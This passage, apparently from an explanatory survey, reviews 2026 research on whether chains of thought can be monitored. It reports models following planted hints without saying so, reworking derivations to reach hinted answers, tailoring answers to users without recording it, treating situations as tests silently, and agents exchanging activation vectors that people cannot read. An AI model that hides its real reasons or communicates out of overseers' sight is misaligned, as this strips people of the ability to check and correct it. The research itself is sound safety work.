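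Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 hard science questions that it could usually answer correctly, because taking a hint is reasonable when a model can't answer the question itself. The simple hint was a wrong answer in the metadata, while the complex hint gave the wrong answer as a calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4. If the letters are numbered from A = 0, X is 23 and D is 3. Their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which stands for option C.

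A second language model judged whether the chain of thought referred to the planted answer or, for the complex hint, worked through the calculation. The main measure was

Δ is the share of questions where the model follows the hint without mentioning it, minus the share where it picks the same option with no hint.

With the simple hint, Δ ranged from 0.03 for two open-weight models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With the complex hint, it fell close to zero for most models and to 0.05 for GPT-5.5. The highest value with the complex hint was 0.17, for a Qwen model that was given a different kind of puzzle. The drop fits the argument of Emmons and colleagues, although the models may also have been less willing to follow a hint once they had to reason about it.

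The models often mentioned the hints they followed even when they didn't have to. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 could multiply large numbers almost as well without writing anything down, so it could have worked out some hints silently. Yet the rate of following a hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and hint type. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made mentioning hints a habit. If so, further training could also remove it.

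They saw such a change in OLMo 3, a model whose developers published versions from several stages of training. After training on worked examples, it followed the simple hint in 19% of attempts and hid this in 43% of those cases, corrected for chance. It often found the right answer, noticed that the hint conflicted with it, and openly switched to the hinted answer, as in "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After further training to prefer a stronger model's responses to a weaker model's, it followed the hint in only 15% of attempts but hid this in 57% of them. It now tended to rework its derivation until it reached the hinted answer.

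### What a mention proves

A model can mention a hint without relying on it, so the judges in *Lie to Me* (2026) count a hint only if the model used it as a reason for its answer, not if the model mentioned it only to dismiss it. Even a perfect score on hints would leave the rest of the text untested. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) notes that the other steps may not affect the answer and that the text may omit other important influences. It suggests removing or rewording single steps to see whether the answer changes. For the corridor robot, one could change "the trip home takes 0.40" to "the trip home takes 0.10" in the model's own text. If the robot still turns back, it probably wasn't using that sentence.

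Which text people read also matters, because many models write a long chain of thought and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither, so someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of the cases.

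An agent gets much of its information from tools, such as a search of the user's email, and the standard test does not cover this. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, asked 15 open-weight models about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and included signs of which side the user favoured. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. When it came from a tool, every model was less likely to record a decision to suit the user, and the share of responses that followed the user's preference without recording this decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven and widened it for four.

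Gema and colleagues also measured how much a reader gains from the chain of thought. They asked GPT-5.6-Luna to score how far each response was tailored to the user's preference, then measured the chance that it scored a random tailored response above a random untailored one (guessing gives 0.5). With the chain of thought, GPT-5.6-Luna achieved 0.71 to 0.73. Without it, the result was only 0.01 to 0.02 lower when the preference was in the user's message, and not clearly different when the preference came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker reader, gained slightly more from the chain of thought, but for both models most of the useful evidence was in the answer itself.

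### Influences that leave no trace

A model may also fail to mention an influence on an answer that it could not have reached without writing. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave small open-weight models patient records with 22 attributes and asked them to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They then removed one attribute and compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis. If p₁ is the success rate with the attribute and p₀ the rate without it, at least

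(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct diagnoses must owe something to the attribute. With rates of 50% and 40%, for example, this is a fifth.

Bürger and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought, so the chain of thought could not be a justification for an answer the model already had. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, but the model's output almost never included either as a reason.

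To find out where the influence entered, they took chains of thought written without the attribute, stopped each one where the model had settled on a diagnosis, and then added the attribute to the record. Adding it this late produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence had come earlier, by changing what the model wrote. A reader would see reasoning that did lead to the diagnosis, but would not learn that the patient's sex had influenced that reasoning.

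These results are compatible with those of Dhoot and colleagues. A model that decodes a hint by arithmetic needs several steps to do so, and those steps are visible, whereas a patient's sex can slightly influence many steps without any of them being about it. Bürger and colleagues expect a chain of thought to become informative about a factor once the model needs enough consecutive steps to process it.

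They describe a useful chain of thought as an abstraction that leaves out most of the computation but names the key factors. They concede that "key" is vague. A model could also get full marks on their score by calling every attribute influential. The activation rate for logical rules has the same weakness.

### More reasoning without writing

The argument from necessity depends on models being unable to do some tasks without writing out their reasoning, but they can now do more without it than they used to. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, links this ability to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some changes to the network's architecture also increase it. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what appears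 in its chain of thought. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but the researchers conclude that chains of thought will become harder to rely on as models improve.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) similarly finds that visible reasoning is becoming less informative.

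### Turning activations into words

If more of the reasoning stays inside the network, people can try to read it there. Someone has to choose the concepts for probes and name the features for sparse autoencoders, but some newer methods produce words directly.

The Jacobian lens converts activations from a model's middle layers into lists of related words. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a small change in each of a layer's numbers would change each number further on, and the lens uses an average of these tables over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, computes a table for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. This version more reliably reveals the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's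 Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, apply a similar projection at every token of a chain of thought, then train a classifier on the resulting patterns to detect unfaithful reasoning.

A natural language autoencoder writes whole descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study:

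activation h → description in words → reconstructed activation ĥ

One copy, the verbalizer, learns to describe the activation h. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and learns to recover h from it. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to bring the reconstruction ĥ close to h. Leaving important information out of the description makes the reconstruction worse, so the verbalizer learns to include it.

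This training does not reward descriptions for being true. The verbalizer and reconstructor resemble the sender and receiver in the photograph game, which succeeded with symbols that did not name the objects in the pictures. The verbalizer could learn to write "the user is a doctor" whenever the conversation is formal, and the reconstructor could learn to interpret that phrase as a sign of formality. Both start as copies of a model that already uses words with their ordinary meanings, which makes a private code less likely but doesn't rule it out.

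Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the descriptions separately. They tested whether the descriptions revealed facts one could infer from the context, such as a user's occupation, and found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models. They also compared individual findings with other evidence, including other interpretability methods and the effects of changing the prompt. In another test, AI agents investigated a model deliberately trained to misbehave, and agents with the descriptions did better than those using other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes took a situation to be a test without saying so.

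An accurate description could still include information the model never uses, just as a successful probe can detect such information. One could test this by editing a description, having the reconstructor turn it back into activations, and putting these into the model to see whether its behaviour changes to match the edit. By December 2026, Lindsey judged that translating activations into text was proving tractable but not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

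### Messages in text or in vectors

Language models that work together usually send each other text. This is slow, and each token reduces a vector of thousands of internal numbers to one choice from a vocabulary. Several groups have therefore let models exchange the vectors directly.

In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), Ramesh and Li pause the receiving model partway through its layers, merge in the sending model's activations and let it continue. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses the cache, where a model stores its internal results for text it has already processed. A small trained network converts the sender's cache into a form the receiver can use. The agents in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also reason without choosing words, by feeding their own activations back in as input. They then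 pass on their caches, and only the last agent writes an answer.

| Researchers | What the receiver gets | Reported advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and Li | Activations from one layer | Up to 27% better results than with text, for under a quarter of the computation |
| Fu and colleagues | A converted cache | About 3–5% higher accuracy than with text, in half the time |
| Zou and colleagues | A cache that includes unwritten reasoning | Up to 14.6% higher accuracy, with 71–84% fewer tokens |

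The figures with "up to" are best cases, and the three projects used different tasks and models, so the table can't show which method is best. The agents save time and tokens by skipping most of the writing, but their gains in accuracy are harder to explain.

When agents exchange caches instead of text, people can no longer read the messages or tell how to change their meaning. A text message between two agents is everything the receiver got from the sender, whereas a chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the model. Suppose one corridor robot tells another that the charger is in use until noon. A person can read the message, check it against the charger, change "in use" to "free" and see whether the second robot comes back. If the robots exchange caches, a person can still change the numbers but doesn't know which change would mean "free". The receiver may also act on details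 that the sender would never have put into words.

Text doesn't guarantee that both agents interpret a message as a person would. Agents trained together could give ordinary words private meanings, like the pairs whose successes hid a misunderstanding. But a person can at least look for a mismatch between the words and what the receiver does. The sender could add a written summary to each vector message, but the summary would be another description that someone would have to test against what the receiver acted on.
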